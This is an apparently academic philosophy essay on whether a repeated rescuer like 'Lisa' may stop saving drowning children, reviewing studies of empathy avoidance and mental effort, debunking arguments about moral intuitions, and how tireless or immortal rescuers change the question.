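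The replication also had a problem, because its instructions didn't control what people expected. A third of the participants who had been told about a donation question said afterwards that they hadn't expected one, and more than half of the others said they had. When the researchers instead grouped participants by what they said they had expected, those who had expected a request for money reported more compassion than the rest, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Hagman and colleagues don't think this refutes every version of the idea that people regulate their compassion, but the 2011 experiment is now weak support for the claim that people excuse Lisa because they have numbed themselves.

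### The work of feeling for others

People might also avoid empathy because it is hard work. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) tested this in 11 online studies with 1,204 participants. In a typical study, people chose between two decks of cards forty times, and each choice brought up a photograph of a person, with no request for money or help. One deck required them to share the person's feelings and write about them, while the other required them to stay detached and describe outward features such as age and gender.

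On average, participants chose the empathy deck only 36 per cent of the time, which was 0.64 standard deviations below an even split. They avoided happy faces as much as sad or angry ones, so they weren't just protecting themselves from distress. When one study also had participants choose between imaginary payments for the two tasks, they wanted an average of 39 cents more to empathise than to stay detached.

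With each new photograph, the odds that participants would choose empathy fell by about 2 per cent, which would more than halve the odds over forty choices. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing what happens to someone at pond after pond. But writing about forty strangers is also tedious, and participants may have turned to the easier deck out of boredom.

In two of the studies, the researchers told some participants that they were better at empathy than 95 per cent of other people, and told others that they were average. The first group chose empathy about half the time, so they no longer avoided it. The second group chose it 22 per cent of the time in one study and 33 per cent in the other. *Empathy at the Gates*, a discussion of empathy's role in moral decisions, contrasts the view that empathy is a limited resource that runs out with overuse with the view that people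 choose whether to empathise by weighing the drawbacks against the benefits. The effect of praise fits the second view better, because there is no obvious reason why praise would restore a depleted resource.

Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025), in *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, repeated the task with 296 Americans and added photographs of groups. Participants chose empathy for 34 per cent of the individuals, much as in the earlier studies, but for 53 per cent of the groups. They still rated empathising with a group as slightly more effortful than describing it. One likely reason for the difference is that groups are harder to describe than individuals, so describing them saved little effort. The photographs of groups also showed people's whole bodies, which gave more clues to their feelings. Seeing a group did not put participants off empathising, although it should have if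 scarce attention always makes each person in a crowd matter less.

Two studies of people with brain damage raise doubts about whether effort explains the choice. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* compared patients with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, with other patients and with healthy people. The 24 healthy participants found empathy clearly more effortful than describing, but those who found it hardest were not noticeably less likely to choose it. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, a study of damage to a region at the front of the brain, also found no reliable link between effort and choice. Cameron and colleagues had found a correlation between the two of only −0.23 in a far larger sample. Studies with groups of about 20 people could easily miss a link that weak, but even if the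 link is real, it leaves most of the differences in people's choices unexplained.

Reluctance to empathise is also different from a judgement about duty. A surgeon may stop imagining each patient's fear after a few years and still think every patient on the list must have the operation. Lisa could likewise become numb to the children without believing it is permissible to leave them. To connect these studies with the intuition, we would need evidence that people who avoid feeling for victims also come to think less is owed to them.

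### What tiredness might measure

Psychologists disagree about mental tiredness much as they disagree about empathy. According to the depleted-resource theory, self-control uses up something in the brain that takes time to recover. *The Sense Of Effort* (Székely and Michael, 2020) describes an experiment that seemed to support this. People who had to write without using common letters were then worse at recalling strings of digits in reverse order than people who had written freely.

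Székely and Michael give several reasons to doubt the theory. Replication attempts published in 2016 raised serious doubts about whether such effects exist. The brain uses perhaps 1 per cent more energy during a demanding task than at rest, so a few minutes' work is unlikely to exhaust its supply. People also try harder and perform better when the reward goes up, which they couldn't do if that supply had run out.

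In 2013 the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the feeling of effort is a conscious measurement of the costs of continuing a task. *When do we experience effort?* quotes them as adding "especially the opportunity cost". Attention is scarce, so doing any demanding task means giving up something else. Revising from the same textbook feels harder when friends are laughing in the next room. The theory also explains why rewards help, because a larger reward for the task makes the alternatives less attractive by comparison. It explains the letters experiment less easily, if that effect is real, since it isn't obvious why effort on one task should make people worse at the next.

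The dispute isn't settled. *When do we experience effort?* argues that explanations of effort in terms of cost face decisive objections. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* combines the rival theories, allowing that energy, more attractive alternatives and limited processing capacity may all contribute. It adds that the parts of the brain that do effortful work may gradually weaken with use.

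The choice of theory matters for the debunking argument, which holds that Lisa would feel tired whether or not she had a good reason to stop. Suppose two women have each saved a hundred children tonight. One has friends waiting for her at the theatre, and the other would otherwise spend the evening in an airport lounge. On the depleted-resource theory they should be equally tired, because they have done the same work. On Kurzban's theory the first woman should find the next rescue more of an effort, because she is missing more. Her tiredness would then partly reflect what she would give up by continuing, which moderates regard as a good reason for a limit, so a debunker could no longer claim that it is unrelated to whether she has a good reason to stop.

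This helps moderates less than they might hope. With an accurate sense of effort, Lisa would know roughly what another rescue takes from her, but not whether that outweighs a child's life. Székely and Michael also think the brain estimates these costs and benefits by rules of thumb, which can go wrong. Their theory covers only mental effort, so it may not apply to Lisa's aching arms.

The experiment with €100 shows that rested people can respond to opportunity cost too. Participants who had listed three ways to spend the money thought it reasonable to keep more of it than those who had thought about a piece of paper. Both groups had the same amount to lose, and there is no reason to think the first group was more tired. They had only thought about what they would be giving up. The effect was small, at about 2 per cent of the variation in answers. But unlike any of the studies of empathy or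 compassion fade, the experiment changed a possible cause and then measured a judgement about what was reasonable.

### From a tired helper to a rested reader

These experiments do not establish that fatigue makes people think Lisa may stop. The experiments on effort and empathy examine people who are doing something demanding and would like to stop, whereas someone reading about Lisa is usually sitting comfortably and has not been rescuing anyone. The students who saw photographs of hungry children were in a position more like the reader's, but the researchers measured what they gave and felt, not what they thought anyone was obliged to do. Bruder and Tanyi did ask about obligation, though mostly in cases of a single sacrifice. Braddock's argument depends on the causes of such intuitions being unreliable, so it needs more direct evidence that fatigue produces this one.

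Debunkers can say that readers imagine Lisa's exhaustion as their own, or apply a rule of thumb learned from a lifetime of getting tired. But readers might also infer that she is exhausted and deliberately count this in her favour. Her fatigue would then affect their judgement because they regard it as a reason.

In *How to Gauge Moral Intuitions?*, Bruder and Tanyi report that participants in the German survey also said how bad they would feel if they refused the sacrifice. They expected to feel less bad when the demand was higher. In all six stories, people who expected to feel less bad were more likely to deny that morality demanded the sacrifice, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.57. These correlations are much stronger than the link between effort and avoiding empathy. But they don't show whether the expected feeling or the judgement comes first, since someone who already thinks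 a refusal is permissible has little reason to expect guilt.

### A test with 480 rescues

To find out whether fatigue matters, researchers could vary how tired Lisa is while keeping her losses the same. They could tell readers that she never tires, but readers might not take this in, as many of Hagman and colleagues' participants ignored what they were told about donations. Readers would find it easier to believe that she isn't tired if the rescues were spaced out.

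In one version, Lisa is 65 and has just saved 480 children in four ten-hour days. In the other, she is also 65 and has saved one child a month for forty years. In both, she has spent 40 hours on rescues and owed $96,000, which the bank collected yesterday. Now she comes across one more child. The first Lisa is worn out, while the second has had a month's rest. Half the readers of each version would also learn that the bank has refunded everything.

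Readers would then say whether Lisa must save this child or may walk past, and separately how good it would be to save the child. They could therefore call a rescue admirable but optional, which the German surveys did not allow. The researchers would also ask readers to estimate how tired Lisa was and how much she had lost, to check whether they had understood the story.

If fatigue causes the intuition, more readers should excuse the Lisa who has worked for four days, whether or not she gets her money back. If her total loss causes it, more should excuse her when she gets no refund, however her work is spaced. Both fatigue and loss might matter. If almost no one excused the rested Lisa who had lost $96,000, that would be awkward for Timmerman. The study would need to be large, since Hagman and colleagues calculate that an experiment of this form needs 787 people to have a good chance of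 detecting a small effect of one factor on another.

The same story could test other possible causes. Some readers could learn that all the children went to the same school and see them in one photograph. If these readers were less willing to let Lisa stop than readers who saw 481 separate faces, part of the intuition would come from how people picture a crowd. Other readers could first spend half an hour on the empathy task, to test whether people who are weary of others' feelings are more willing to let her stop.

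Bruder and Tanyi suggest methods for testing whether an intuition is immediate and whether it survives reflection. Some participants would answer under time pressure or while memorising numbers, and others would think aloud and reconsider their first response. If participants thought aloud about Lisa's case, researchers could also see whether they mention her aching arms, her money or the hopelessness of the task, but would miss any influence the participants weren't aware of.

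Mortality would be the hardest limit to test. None of the experiments above varies how long the helper will live, and people may be unable to imagine what an evening is worth to someone who will live ten thousand years. Researchers could compare how readers judge Lisa at 25 and at 85, but she would also seem frailer at 85, and readers might excuse her for that rather than for having fewer years left.

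If fatigue did affect the answers, the researchers would still need to know whether imagining tiredness had swayed readers or whether they had treated it as a reason for leniency. To find out, they could show each reader both versions side by side. Some might say that an exhausted woman deserves more leniency than a rested one who has lost just as much. Others might be surprised that they had treated the two differently and change their answer.

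## Whether such causes discredit the intuition

*Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology* distinguishes two ways to attack an appeal to intuition. A critic can deny that people have the intuition, or accept that they have it and deny that it is evidence. The German surveys bear on the first challenge. The second would remain open even if researchers ran the experiment with 480 rescues and found that readers excused the exhausted Lisa far more often than the rested one. We would learn something about why people let her stop, but not whether they were making a mistake.

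### The two premises

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives debunking arguments a standard form. The causal premise is that we hold a moral belief because of an intuition, and that some process explains the intuition. The epistemic premise is that this process does not track moral truth, so it could easily have given us the intuition even if the intuition were false. It follows that we aren't justified in holding the belief. Kahane has evolution in mind, but other causes fit the same form. For repeated rescue, the argument would go like this:

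1. People believe that Lisa may stop because it seems so to them, and human limits explain why it seems so.
2. Human limits would make it seem so whether or not she really had this permission.
3. So people aren't justified in believing that she may stop, unless they have other grounds for it.

The first premise doesn't require a complete psychological explanation. Kahane thinks it may be enough to make a debunking explanation significantly more plausible than the claim that the belief came from a truth-tracking process. A debunker could therefore be unsure whether fatigue or crowding influences readers more. But even this modest standard is hard to meet, because experiments have not yet shown that either leads people to excuse Lisa.

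The second premise assumes there is a truth about Lisa's duty that doesn't depend on human attitudes. Some philosophers deny this and think our deepest concerns are the source of moral values. On their view, there is no independent truth for those concerns to miss. Kahane concludes that debunking arguments of this kind have no force against people like Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism who rejected such independent truths. Someone who thinks morality is a set of rules people make for living together could agree that human limits explain the permission to stop. They could still accept the narrower criticism that readers wrongly picture the hundredth rescue as harder or less useful than it is.

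### Lisa's exhaustion and the reader's

A magistrate may give a thief a light sentence because the magistrate wants to go home, or because the thief was starving. Either could explain the sentence, but only the thief's hunger could help justify it. Similarly, readers might excuse Lisa because they are tired of thinking about drowning children, or because they have considered what thirty years at the ponds have done to her.

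If the reader's own weariness is the cause, the second premise is easy to accept. What Lisa owes can't depend on how tired someone is when they read about her, so people on all sides should discount the judgement. The case is harder when readers imagine her fatigue so well that they begin to feel it. The feeling might just make them want the story to end, but it might also help them understand how bad her situation is, much as wincing at someone's burn helps us understand that it hurts.

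If readers are responding to Lisa's own exhaustion, the second premise is what the first two positions disagree about. Those who think the intuition is an artefact say that readers who excuse her for being exhausted are responding to the wrong thing, and those who think human limits justify the permission disagree. An experiment showing that readers excuse Lisa because she is exhausted would fit both views equally well.

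Philosophers have had a similar argument about runaway trolleys. Most people would divert a trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, but wouldn't push a stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that cases like the footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. Singer discussed these results in his 2005 article *Ethics and Intuitions*. Our ancestors lived in small groups where people could only hurt each other up close, which may be why pushing someone alarms us and throwing a switch doesn't. Singer doesn't think it matters morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, so he sees no point in looking for a principle to justify our different reactions.

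Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, objects that this argument rests entirely on its moral premise. Brain scans can't show that it is morally irrelevant whether a killing is up close and personal. We have to judge that by reflection, and once we have, the argument is just as good without the scans or the evolutionary history. Singer had already conceded that Greene's data can't prove any moral view right or wrong without a further moral argument. According to Roskies (2018), everyone in the debate agrees that the neuroscience doesn't lead directly to an ethical conclusion. They still disagree about whether the factors that trigger the emotional response are morally irrelevant. Greene considers it self-evident that they are.

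Berker also criticises the idea that emotional judgements are unreliable because they rely on mental shortcuts. The best-known studies of shortcuts concern logic and probability, where researchers know the right answers and so can see when a shortcut gives a wrong one, but people disagree about the right answers in ethics. This is a problem for the suggestion that people excuse Lisa by misapplying a rule of thumb that protects tired creatures from collapse, because we can't know that they are misapplying it unless we already know that she must go on.

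Psychology can do more when both sides agree that a factor is irrelevant. Tedesco describes a pair of Unger's cases in which a trolley is about to kill six people, and you can stop it by steering a heavy skater into its path by remote control. Most people don't approve of using the skater when the only alternative is to let the six die, but most do when there are two more options, each of which would kill other people. Some philosophers doubt Unger's results. But hardly anyone thinks that adding options you don't take could make it permissible to kill the skater, so if the results hold, people must be wrong in at least one version.

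If seeing the children in one school photograph made readers less willing to let Lisa stop, that would discredit the intuition more than a result about her exhaustion would. Moderates and extremists could agree that the layout of the photographs doesn't matter, and no one could have discovered its influence just by thinking about the case. Berker allows neuroscience a related but indirect role, giving clues about what our judgements are responding to. Berker compares these clues to a mathematician friend's suggestion to try a particular theorem, which may help you find a proof but isn't part of it.

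### How much the intuition would still count

The following figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning, and do not come from any study. Suppose you think it equally likely that there is a moral limit to what Lisa must do and that there isn't. You also think that people would have a 90 per cent chance of judging that she may stop if the limit is real, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. You then learn that people do judge this. The judgement is nine times as likely if the limit is real, so you should now be 90 per cent confident in the limit:

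0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose you discover that human limits would give people an 80 per cent chance of making this judgement even if there were no moral limit. The judgement is then only slightly more likely if the limit is real, and your confidence should be about 53 per cent:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

You have lost most of your evidence for a limit on the duty to rescue, but that isn't evidence against one. The judgement would count against a limit only if people were more likely to make it when there was no limit than when there was one.

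The table shows the results if you start with more or less confidence, perhaps because of other arguments. In every row, the chance that people make the judgement if the limit is real stays at 90 per cent.

| Chance of the judgement if there is no limit | Confidence if you start at 20% | If you start at 50% | If you start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| 45% | 33% | 67% | 89% |
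| 80% | 22% | 53% | 82% |
| 90% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The 45 per cent row is for someone who thinks there is an even chance that the explanation from human limits is correct, and so averages 10 and 80. The experiments have settled little, so this may be closer to our situation. It also fits Kahane's view that when a distorting influence explains only some of our moral beliefs, and we can roughly judge its strength, our justification should fall in proportion.

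The fact that many people agree about Lisa adds little support for the intuition. Human judges all tire and die, so whatever misleads one of them is likely to mislead the others. If twenty judges were independent, and each was only as informative as in the 80 per cent row, their agreement would raise your confidence from 50 to about 91 per cent.

In *The demandingness of morality*, Berkey (2016) argues that Scheffler and the philosopher Richard Miller defend moderate views by appealing to intuitions that we have strong reason to think are unreliable. Berkey draws the suitably cautious conclusion that we must take seriously the possibility that well-off people have to do much more than moderates usually accept.

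People who think exhaustion justifies Lisa's permission to stop needn't accept the 80 per cent figure. They can say that readers who think carefully about her exhaustion are noticing why she may stop, and that if exhaustion were no excuse, those readers probably wouldn't judge that she may. So we can't use the calculation to decide whether her exhaustion is a reason, because anyone who fills in the numbers has already taken a view on that.

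### Whether the single pond goes too

Extremists who distrust intuitions about Lisa usually still rely on the judgement that the walker must save the child in the single pond. Timmerman objects that they can't trust one judgement and distrust the other. If both are reliable, we have reason to reject Singer's principle, and if neither is, the single pond doesn't support it.

Timmerman adds that the argument doesn't depend on either judgement being reliable. Singer uses the single pond to show readers that they already believe the principle, and Timmerman uses Lisa's case to show them that they don't. If the question is what readers' own beliefs commit them to, it doesn't matter whether their judgements about Lisa are true. This defends Timmerman's criticism of Singer, but someone who wants to know whether Lisa really may stop still needs to know whether the judgements are reliable.

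The claim that we must trust both judgements or neither is a good reply to people who distrust all intuitions about cases. It is weaker against the explanation from fatigue, numbness and crowding, which hardly applies to the single pond. Those causes could distort our judgement about endless rescue and leave our judgement about the single pond reliable.

The debunker has more trouble if both judgements come from sympathy. Perhaps we think the walker must wade in because we feel strongly for one child, and think Lisa may stop because that feeling has faded by the hundredth. The hundredth child needs help as much as the first, so sympathy would be a poor guide to what children need from us, and we might wonder why we should trust it at the single pond. The debunker could reply that sympathy is reliable until it fades. That is a fair answer, but only if we have some other reason to think sympathy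 is reliable before then.

Evolutionary explanations carry a similar risk. Greene finds it uncomfortable to admit that we ignore distant children because of an accident of evolution and still insist that we are justified in ignoring them. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why we believe we should help anyone at all. If we removed evolution's influence from our beliefs about aid, we might end up caring about no one rather than about everyone equally. An explanation this broad would also discredit the single-pond judgement.

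Davis looks for separate causes that would discredit the judgement in favour of helping. People may say that we must help strangers because saying so makes them look virtuous without requiring any sacrifice. They may also be repeating what their political side believes. Davis cites evidence that Democrats in the United States treat non-citizens more like members of their own group than Republicans do, and concludes that we should throw out all the intuitions in this area.

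These suspicions seem reasonable about foreign aid, but they are less convincing about a toddler in knee-deep water. Republicans and Democrats are unlikely to disagree about whether to pull the child out. People may well want to look good when they condemn a walker who leaves the child to drown, but that doesn't mean they would think differently in private. Davis therefore gives us more reason to doubt claims about donations than the duty at the single pond.

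The two judgements may also differ in strength. Nefsky and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Rescuing Ourselves from the Pond Analogy*, imagine a city where children fall into ponds so often that anyone who saved every child they could would never get anywhere. They find it very difficult to say what a person in this city may do, but they have no doubt that someone who passes a single pond must save the child. Even if both judgements came from equally reliable sources, we could reasonably give up the hesitant one and keep the firm one.

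Nefsky and Tenenbaum also point out that people who have already given a lot to charity must still save the child in the single pond. This counts against Timmerman's suggestion that we judge the single pond as we do because we assume the walker has no history of such sacrifices. Moderates usually reply that the single pond is an unusual event, while chances to donate are always there. Nefsky and Tenenbaum answer that this already assumes a moral difference between the pond and a donation. Without one, the pond would be just another of our daily chances to help. Their objection makes it harder to explain how the judgement about Lisa and the one about the single pond can both be true, though it doesn't show that the judgement about Lisa is false.

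### Principles that don't depend on cases

Extremists can avoid the problem by not relying on the single pond case. As Timmerman notes, Singer is sceptical of intuitions about particular cases but not of intuitions about abstract principles. Singer is presumably confident in the principle because he finds it plausible on its own, so his confidence could survive even if both judgements about drowning children were unreliable.

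The 2005 article explains why Singer wants to do without cases. Many philosophers use a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our moral theory and our considered judgements until they fit together. Rawls compared this to testing a scientific theory against data. Singer rejects the comparison because a scientific theory is meant to explain the data, whereas a moral theory is meant to tell us what to do. A good moral theory could therefore contradict all our ordinary judgements. Some philosophers have broadened the method to let us discard any judgement we have reason to doubt, but Singer thinks this makes it almost empty.

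Singer admits that we can't discard every intuition, since even utilitarianism needs a starting point about what is good. He suggests that a few judgements have a rational basis, such as that five deaths are worse than one, or the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that, from the point of view of the universe, no one's good matters more than anyone else's. Singer doubts that such ideas came from evolution, because evolution would not have favoured a love of humanity in general. As further evidence that reasoning can overrule emotion, he cites Greene's finding that people who approved of pushing the stranger took longer to answer.

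That finding has not held up well. Berker explains that Greene's team included cases that were hardly dilemmas, since almost everyone quickly said no, and these cases lowered the average time for that answer. When the team left them out, they found no reliable difference in response times. Other researchers later reanalyzed the data and found that it contradicted the prediction.

Kahane doubts that principles can escape evolutionary debunking so easily. Suppose someone spends all day counting the blades of grass in their own garden. A critic points out that their garden isn't special, so they should count all the grass in the world. The critic is more consistent, but if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is too. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for the people close to us, we can't justify that concern by extending it to everyone. Utilitarians also need to know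 what makes a life go well, and Kahane thinks the belief that pain is bad is an obvious candidate for an evolutionary explanation.

Sidgwick's axiom also leaves a gap in the argument about Lisa. She can agree that, from the point of view of the universe, each child's life matters far more than her evening at the theatre, and still think she has a prerogative to go. To show that she must stay, Singer needs the principle from the 1972 article. Nefsky and Tenenbaum think this principle is easy to reject, and that the comparison between a donation and the single pond is the more powerful argument. If they are right, Singer can avoid Timmerman's objection only by giving up the best evidence for the conclusion.

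### The standoff over method

Tedesco traces the disagreement to how much support an intuition needs. Sobel found that the moderates' complaint assumes that losses a morality requires count for more than losses it allows, and extremists ask moderates to justify this assumption. Tedesco points out that extremists are themselves assuming that we shouldn't rely on an intuitive distinction until someone has explained why it matters.

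Kagan accepts that rule and forbids "dangling distinctions", his term for distinctions we draw but cannot support. Hooker thinks some convictions are credible before we have any theory to support them, because explanations have to end somewhere. Both use reflective equilibrium, so neither can win simply by appealing to it. Moderates who follow Hooker can say that Lisa's permission needs no further defence, but extremists who follow Kagan will disagree.

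Tedesco tries to settle the matter with the neuroscience of trolley cases, arguing that if our intuitions may be little more than a residue of evolution, we should scrutinise each one before relying on it, as Kagan recommends. But Tedesco doesn't go as far as Singer, and would keep reflective equilibrium.

Berker's objection also applies here, since we need a reason to think emotional responses are less reliable before we can discount them because of their origin. The brain scans also concerned people's reactions to harming others, so they are weak evidence about the distinction between losses that morality requires and losses it allows. The neuroscience therefore probably doesn't settle the dispute.

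Even if Tedesco is right about method, moderates can keep their view, but they have to support Lisa's permission to stop with something besides the feeling that she has it. They might appeal to the difficulty of going on, the size of her total loss or her claim to a life of her own, and the debate would then be about how good those reasons are. Extremists would have to meet the same standard for the duty at the single pond. They can point out that the walker loses little and the child would lose everything, but they also need to explain why this creates a duty and not just a very good reason to help.

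### From Lisa to other rescuers

The last step in the argument from human limits is that the permission to stop may not extend to an agent without those limits. If we discredit the intuition that Lisa may stop, we can't use it to show that a tireless rescuer may stop too, but we also can't infer that the tireless rescuer must go on. Similarly, if we find out that a thermometer is broken, we can't rely on its reading to conclude that the kitchen is warm, but we haven't learned that the kitchen is cold, let alone what the temperature is in the garden.

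Once we set aside our intuitions about aid, Davis thinks we should accept what follows from whichever moral theory we favour on independent grounds, and these theories differ widely on how much Lisa must do. A simple consequentialist will say that she must keep rescuing children for a very long time, because saving a child does more good than keeping $200. A simple contractualist, who asks whether a moral principle is justifiable to each person individually, will probably say she must continue until her losses have transformed her life. Until then, each child has a stronger complaint about drowning than she has about losing the money. On the minimalist view that Davis prefers, Lisa may walk past even the first pond, since she never agreed to help.

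These theories could also give different verdicts on a tireless rescuer. The consequentialist would tell it to continue for as long as that did the most good. The contractualist would need to know whether the rescuer had anything to lose, since otherwise it would have no complaint to weigh against a child's. The minimalist view might not cover such a rescuer, but if it did, the rescuer would owe the children nothing unless it had agreed to help them. Each verdict follows from the theory, whether or not the intuition about Lisa has been debunked.

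Similarly, if human limits justify Lisa's permission to stop, we could trust the intuition about her, but we couldn't infer from her exhaustion what a tireless rescuer must do. A sick note excuses one pupil from a race, but that doesn't mean the healthy pupils have to run. They have to run only if a school rule requires it. Likewise, a tireless rescuer must go on only if it has a duty to rescue and nothing else excuses it.

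## What changes when each human limit is removed

We can take away Lisa's limits one at a time to find out what might excuse a tireless rescuer. We have to remove the financial loss first, because at $200 a child she would lose $38,400 in a sixteen-hour day and would probably go broke long before she wore out. Suppose the hackers have given up, so each rescue takes five minutes of her time and nothing else. Every morning a certain number of children appear in the ponds, and each can survive until the next morning.

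### More hours and more hands

If Lisa sleeps for eight hours and works the other sixteen without a break, she can save 192 children a day. If she never slept or got tired, she could save 288.

Suppose 200 children arrive each day. The Lisa who sleeps works every waking minute, and eight children still drown. The sleepless Lisa saves all 200 in 16 hours and 40 minutes and has the other 31 per cent of the day to herself. But if 300 arrive, twelve children drown and the sleepless Lisa has no free time either.

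Lisa saves one child at a time partly because she can attend to only one. A third rescuer might never tire and also be able to carry out ten rescues at once, as a computer program might by running ten copies of itself. It could save 2,880 children a day, so saving 200 would use about 7 per cent of its capacity.

The table shows how much of each rescuer's capacity is left over, and how many children drown when it runs out.

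| Rescuer | 100 arrive | 200 arrive | 300 arrive | 3,000 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works 16 hours, one child at a time | 48% left | none left, 8 drown | none left, 108 drown | none left, 2,808 drown |
| Works 24 hours, one child at a time | 65% left | 31% left | none left, 12 drown | none left, 2,712 drown |
| Works 24 hours, ten children at a time | 97% left | 93% left | 90% left | none left, 120 drown |

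In these cases fatigue matters only because it reduces the hours Lisa can work. She could go to the theatre every night despite needing sleep if 100 children arrived each day, but she could never go if 300 arrived, even if she never tired. The conflict between rescuing children and having a life therefore seems to arise more because both use her limited capacity than because she gets tired. Extra capacity helps only until enough children arrive to use it up.

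When a rescuer has plenty to spare, moderates have little reason to let it stop. *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds* (Sticker, 2019) quotes Hooker's question about someone who saved a life this morning and can now save another without sacrificing anything. Hooker thinks the second rescue is surely not optional. The rescuer with ten pairs of hands is almost in that position when 200 children arrive, since each rescue takes less than a two-thousandth of its day. Moderates and extremists could agree that it must save them all and still disagree about what it owes when 3,000 arrive.

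### Spare time that doesn't help

Counting minutes can make a duty look lighter than it is. At Alexander's cabin, where a child floats past about once an hour, 24 five-minute rescues would take two hours a day. But anyone who saved them all could never sleep for a whole hour or walk to the next village. A rescuer who didn't need sleep would still have to stay by the river. A rescuer who could act in ten places at once could cover the river and still go elsewhere.

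Alexander feels that it is harsh to demand 37 rescues a day, even from someone who would still have time for everything else. At five minutes each, the rescues would take only about three hours. This reaction is harder to explain by limited capacity. If other people share it, competition for time can't be the whole source of the intuition that a rescuer may stop.

Perhaps people object to leaving one person with a job that belongs to everyone. In *More Drowning Children*, Alexander asks what we would agree to before birth, without knowing whose life we would have. We would want rich people to pay a modest amount into a common fund for those in terrible situations. In an emergency, the nearest person would act for the group. We wouldn't intend the agreement to ruin the life of whoever happened to own the cabin, and Alexander thinks the group should hire a lifeguard or pay the owner. Since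 no such group is doing its part, the owner needn't save every child.

This limit would also protect a tireless owner, because it rests on fairness. But people choosing before birth, knowing they could turn out to be one of the children, might well give more of the work to someone who could do it with 7 per cent of their capacity.

Removing compassion fatigue changes none of the numbers in the table. If Lisa never grew numb, she would still have only sixteen waking hours. She would find it easier to go back to the ponds, which weakens her claim to stop if that claim depends on how hard it is to continue. She might also get less from an evening off, because she would sit through the play thinking of the children as vividly as she did on the first day.

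### A queue that ends and one that doesn't

Mortality limits how many days Lisa has, but not how many children she can save in a day. Suppose a million children are asleep under a spell, and waking one takes five minutes. They don't age, and waiting does them no harm. At 192 a day, Lisa would finish in a little over 14 years, or 18 per cent of an 80-year life. She could also spread the work over the whole 80 years by spending just under three hours a day waking about 34 children.

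An immortal would need the same 14 years, but they would be a vanishing share of an endless life. It could wake one child a day and still finish in about 2,740 years. It is hard to call this too demanding. (An immortal might also be tempted to start tomorrow, since one more day's delay harms nobody. If it thought so every day, no child would ever wake up.)

Living for ever helps a rescuer much less if more children keep arriving at the ponds. If at least as many arrive each day as a rescuer can save, saving as many as possible takes all of Lisa's time until she dies and all of an immortal's time for ever. If fewer arrive, a rescuer has the same share of each day free however long it lives. For example, a sleepless rescuer facing 200 children a day has 31 per cent of its time free whether it lives for 80 years or 80,000.

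Adding up free time over an endless life can also mislead. Someone with five free minutes a day would have unlimited free time in total but could never watch a whole play in one sitting. We need to know how much free time the rescuer has within a period short enough to plan for.

### A limit on the total or on the share

Moderates could limit either the total time a person is required to spend on rescues or the share of their time. Suppose one rule requires at most ten years of a person's life, and another requires at most an eighth of their time. For someone who lives 80 years, both limits come to ten years. If we think either rule would be reasonable for Lisa, we can't tell from her case which is correct.

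Under the first rule, an immortal could work full time for ten years, save about 700,000 children, and then owe nothing for the rest of eternity. It could spend the next million years reading beside the ponds while children drowned. That seems absurd, since the ten years would by then be a tiny part of its life. A permission that grows with past sacrifice could lead to a similar result more slowly, because an immortal's sacrifices keep adding up.

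Under the second rule, an immortal with a sixteen-hour day would save 24 children every day forever. Its total sacrifice would have no limit, but it would keep seven-eighths of its time for itself. This seems a more plausible limit for an immortal, though accepting it means giving up the idea that a person can eventually have done enough for a lifetime.

Moderates would have to say what period the share applies to. If it applied only to a whole life, an immortal could take a million years off before its first rescue without breaking the rule, because any finite break is a negligible part of an endless life. The rule has to apply to a shorter period, such as a day or a year.

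Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, suggests that people try to make their actions and commitments fit together over a limited stretch of time around the present, which moves as they get older. A promise made last year therefore still binds them, while a teenage ambition may not. An immortal's life could consist of many such stretches, each overlapping with the next. A moderate could add that only sacrifices within the current stretch count, so rescues performed ten thousand years ago would no longer excuse a refusal today.

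A cap set as a share of someone's remaining time also stays the same however little time they have left. Demanding an eighth of that time may be harsher on a woman with a week to live than on someone who will live forever. Moderates may not need a cap of either kind. Woollard (2022) argues in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness and arbitrary distinctions* that Hooker's theory can avoid demanding too much without a counterintuitive limit on requirements to aid.

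### Whether an immortal would have anything to lose

These rules protect a rescuer's free time, but an immortal's free time might not be worth protecting. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler argues that our values depend on our mortality. Because our time will run out, we have to decide what is worth doing, and without that pressure it is unclear how far values would guide us. Scheffler also thinks that concepts such as danger and harm get much of their meaning from the fact that we can die, and that safety and benefit would make little sense without danger and harm. In a passage quoted by Ferrero, Scheffler concludes that an eternal life "would, in a sense, be no life at all".

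If Scheffler is right, the second of the three positions on Lisa gains strong support. Scheffler's earlier argument for a prerogative seemed to cover any agent with its own projects, mortal or immortal. But if only mortals can have projects they value, an immortal would have no such projects for a prerogative to protect. Lisa's mortality would then help justify her permission to stop.

Ferrero agrees that these values and concepts are central to our lives, but argues that they depend on what Ferrero calls the structural scarcity of opportunities, not on death. Choosing one option often rules out others for good, and nothing in the chosen option fully replaces what is lost. Someone who moves abroad may miss a sister's childhood, however long they both live. One such loss is enough for scarcity in this sense, whatever other options remain and however good they are.

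The opposite is structural abundance, in which missed options are interchangeable with others or come round again, mistakes and delays do no lasting harm, and there is time to try everything in any order. A mortal could live in abundance if they ran out of new things to do before they died, while an immortal whose choices kept closing off new paths could face scarcity forever. Ferrero presents the immortal case as a conjecture, because it is hard to prove that we can coherently imagine such a life. But it seems at least as easy to imagine as a life in which nothing is ever lost.

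An immortal at the ponds could therefore lose a great deal. If its friends were mortal, it could never get back the 14 years of their lives that it spent waking the sleeping children. If each play ran for only a week, the immortal would never see some of them.

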